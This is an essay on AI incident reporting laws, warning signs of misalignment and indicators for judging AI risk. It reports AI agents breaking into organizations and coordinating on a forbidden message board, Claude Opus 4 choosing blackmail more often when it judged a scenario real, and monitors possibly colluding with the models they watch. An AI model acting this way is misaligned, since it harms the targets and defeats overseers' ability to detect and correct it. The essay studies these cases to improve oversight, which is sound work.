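In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning on to TWA's pilots.

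The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The next year, NASA, which has no power over pilots, took charge of the scheme, and it became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before it publishes a report. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report within ten days, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

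NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year. It warns readers not to use them to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. If reports double, pilots may be making more mistakes or may just be more willing to admit them. The reports are useful mainly for discovering dangers nobody knew about.

An AI engineer who saw agents using a forbidden message board could send in a similar report. Keeping such reports anonymous would be harder, because only a few companies develop frontier models and almost any useful detail would reveal which one was involved. Outsiders would also miss many cases. When Claude models broke into three organizations in 2026, none of the three alerted Anthropic.

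### What AI companies had to report in December 2026

California's reporting law has been in force since January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law reserves this term for single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
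- A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Only the fourth can include a near miss. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for reporting. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in.

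The duty also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less. The law encourages companies to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it, even if somebody dies. A state department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

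Other governments have similar rules:

| | In force in December 2026? | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, under a law aligned with California's | 72 hours |
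| European Union | Yes | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" |

New York's governor thought the state's original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state then amended the bill to match California's law more closely. It kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

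The European duty comes from Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act should cover more models. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days and covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. It is less clear how far the duty covers unreleased models, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

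From 2027 California will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with companies' names removed. Few or no incidents in the first summary would not justify less concern, though people may find it reassuring. The best-known AI incident of 2026 did not have to be reported, and outsiders can't check what the summary leaves out because the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the law that requires these reports mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policies, and says California still has to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

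### The warning signs Barak expects

Companies can also look for signs that a model has become dangerous before it does any harm. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, described some in a July 2026 essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He cannot rule out an AI takeover but thinks people should see warning signs first.

Today's models cheat, disobey and make things up, but Barak argues that these failures are nearly always related to the task, as when a model takes a forbidden shortcut or follows its instructions literally but misses their purpose. Barak calls this "bounded misalignment". A warning sign would be a model that pretends to do its task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. Another would be AI monitors that collude with the models they are supposed to watch.

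Collusion would be especially serious because companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI. Five monitors that each catch half of all misbehaviour would together catch about 97% of it if their mistakes were independent, but they would catch none if all five were colluding with the model they monitor.

The Hugging Face break-in fits Barak's description of bounded misalignment, because the agents were working on a task people had given them. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board, but there is no public evidence that they shared a goal of their own. Barak expects that bounded misalignment could do extreme harm if AI does more important work.

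The main weakness of these signs is that a clever enough schemer would hide them. Barak accepts that tests for scheming will get harder as models become more aware of their situation, and recommends monitoring models throughout training to catch scheming before they are good at it. That should work if models start to scheme before they learn to hide it well, but otherwise monitoring may find nothing.

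Seeing one of Barak's signs should therefore change people's minds much more than not seeing one. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's models are scheming. If the models are scheming, the company's monitors have a 60% chance of finding a sign, and if they aren't, there is a 1% chance of a false alarm. A sign would raise the estimate to 87%, while its absence would lower it to about 4%. If the monitors had only a 10% chance of finding a sign, its absence would lower the estimate only to 9%. Good monitoring is therefore as important to people who want to prove AI safe as to people who fear it.

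Barak also expects that when AI does much of the work of building its successors, misalignment will grow or shrink from one model to the next rather than stay level. After ten models, about a third of it would be left if it shrank by a tenth each time, but there would be 2.6 times as much if it grew by a tenth. The trend over several models on the same test could therefore be more informative than the latest result.

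### Anthropic's proposal for measuring capabilities

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit on development based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text in its first stage of training. Developers would promise not to push the loss below a certain level until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a "concrete milestone", such as a replacement for the monitors that read a model's chain of thought (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

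Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He supported shared measures but thought the loss alone would make a poor limit because it doesn't account for later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, Faisal reports, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three and scored 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

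Kaplan had two other objections, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Companies could make their loss look worse without weakening their models. They might also respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models.

Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, whether they can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Whether models can evade monitors bears most directly on whether safeguards work. The other two measures show how quickly the safeguards need to improve. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside companies and check the figures.

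Anthropic promised in September to let in such auditors. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they would come from several organizations and report incidents. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with them.

An outside check is less useful to the public if the people doing it cannot publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still say that information was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. Readers still have to trust METR,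 but that is better than having only Anthropic's word.

### Six indicators

Six measurements together would give a fairly good idea of whether to worry more or less about AI, though no single one can show whether it is safe. The numerical cut-offs in this table are suggestions, and others could be just as good, provided people agree on them before seeing the results.

| Indicator | Who could measure it | How it can mislead | Reading that should raise concern | Reading that should lower it |
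|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses, and the share that monitors catch | Auditors inside companies | Fewer reports may mean worse detection | Monitors miss more than half of planted incidents, or serious near misses per million tasks double in a year | Monitors catch at least 90% of planted incidents, and serious near misses per million tasks halve two years in a row |
| Dangerous abilities compared with safeguards | Government testing institutes | Real attackers may be more skilled or persistent than testers | Testers get past the safeguards on a dangerous ability within a week | Two independent teams each spend three months trying and fail |
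| Safety when models cannot recognise a test | Outside evaluators who can examine a model's internal activity | Models may recognise a test without showing it | Models misbehave at least twice as often when they do not recognise a test | The rates differ by less than a tenth, in two successive models |
| Changes to danger thresholds | Anyone who keeps the old versions | A change may correct a bad rule, and practice can slip while the text stays the same | A company weakens a requirement less than a year before a model reaches it | Models reach two thresholds, and the company applies rules it wrote at least a year earlier |
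| Scored forecasts | Forecasting organizations | Someone may choose questions that suit one side | At least two-thirds of a fixed set of forecasts turn out to have underestimated AI's abilities and harms | At least two-thirds turn out to have overestimated them, including harms from abilities that AI already has |
| Safety work after public attention fades | Legislatures and company auditors | Companies can relabel other work as safety | Budgets for independent testing fall while the number of new frontier models rises | Budgets keep pace with new models for two years after news coverage has halved |

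Each reading applies to a particular danger. If testers cannot get past a model's safeguards against making biological weapons, people can worry less about that kind of misuse, but they have learned little about loss of control. The last indicator differs from the others, because steady budgets show that somebody will probably notice if AI becomes more dangerous, not that it is less dangerous.

### Promises that are hard to revise quietly

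A company that sees its test results before deciding what counts as safe can usually find a standard that its model meets. This is harder if the company wrote and dated the standard beforehand and lets outsiders judge the result. The smallpox campaign did all three, so an official who wanted to certify a country after 18 months would have had to argue publicly against the two-year rule.

Pachocki's proposal is a partial example, since it would tie further development to a milestone set in advance. But the milestone, "a successor" to present monitors, is vague until someone specifies how much misbehaviour the successor has to catch and who will check that it does.

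California's law makes it harder for large developers to weaken their safety frameworks unnoticed, because they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. They can still weaken a framework, and the fine for breaking the law is at most $1 million per violation. The law counts developers as large only if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

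Writing down what would justify less concern is just as important as writing down what would justify more. Otherwise, people who want more caution can add a new condition each time a company meets the old one. A company and its auditors could agree that if monitors catch 90% of planted incidents for two years, staff may stop reviewing low-risk actions by tested AI agents. The agreement should also specify what would bring the reviews back, such as a new model.

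### What indicators cost

Tracking more indicators produces more false alarms. If each of the six has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 47%. A rule that stopped AI development whenever any indicator looked bad would stop it needlessly almost every other year, and people would soon want to drop the rule. Requiring two bad readings would reduce the chance of a needless stop to 11%, but would miss a real danger that showed up in only one indicator. It would be better to investigate after one bad reading, and restrict the model if the investigation confirms the problem or a second indicator turns bad. Publishing the results of each investigation would also help, because false alarms seem to damage trust less when people understand the reasons for a warning.

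Delays can also cost lives if, as Barak expects, AI helps prevent and cure diseases. Barak wants restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks, and argues that keeping the best models inside companies and governments could make failures harder to notice because fewer people would be looking. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this, as it involved an unreleased model and OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents were responsible. But publishing a dangerous model to learn about its faults makes sense only if those faults are likely to be small.

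Companies can also improve a measurement without making anything safer. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could probably build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so its high loss would make it look weak. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case. Auditors can make gaming harder by using several measures and keeping some tests secret until the model is finished.

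### Applying the indicators to August 2025

In August 2025, David Sacks wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". People could have checked that claim against these six indicators using only the evidence available at the time.

| Indicator | Evidence by 9 August 2025 | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | California's law did not exist yet, the EU's reporting duty was a week old, and companies did not publish how many incidents their monitors caught | Unknown |
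| Abilities and safeguards | OpenAI and Anthropic had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their newest models would help people make biological weapons, but most published tests of those safeguards were their own | Unknown |
| Unrecognised tests | In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and 6.5% where it wrote that it was a test | Raises concern |
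| Danger thresholds | OpenAI loosened its release rule two months before it said its models were approaching a threshold, and Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it released a model that needed it | Raises concern |
| Forecasts | The boldest forecasts of AI's abilities in 2025 had been too high, but GPT-5 was on METR's existing trend | Lowers concern slightly, about speed only |
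| Continuing safety work | President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI, while Britain's testing institute continued its work | Mixed |

The two readings that raise concern also have weaknesses. Anthropic's blackmail experiment was artificial, and a model's written assessment that a situation is real may differ from the assessment it would make in real use. Companies can also have good reasons to change their rules. Anyone who predicted from these readings that catastrophe was near would have gone beyond the evidence, as Sacks did.

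The forecasts supported Sacks only against the boldest predictions. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Its data include models released after Sacks's post.

Sacks would have needed good measurements of the first two indicators to say that the danger as a whole had passed, and nobody had those measurements. A government that noticed this in August 2025 could have asked the companies to plant test incidents in their own systems and publish how many their monitors caught.
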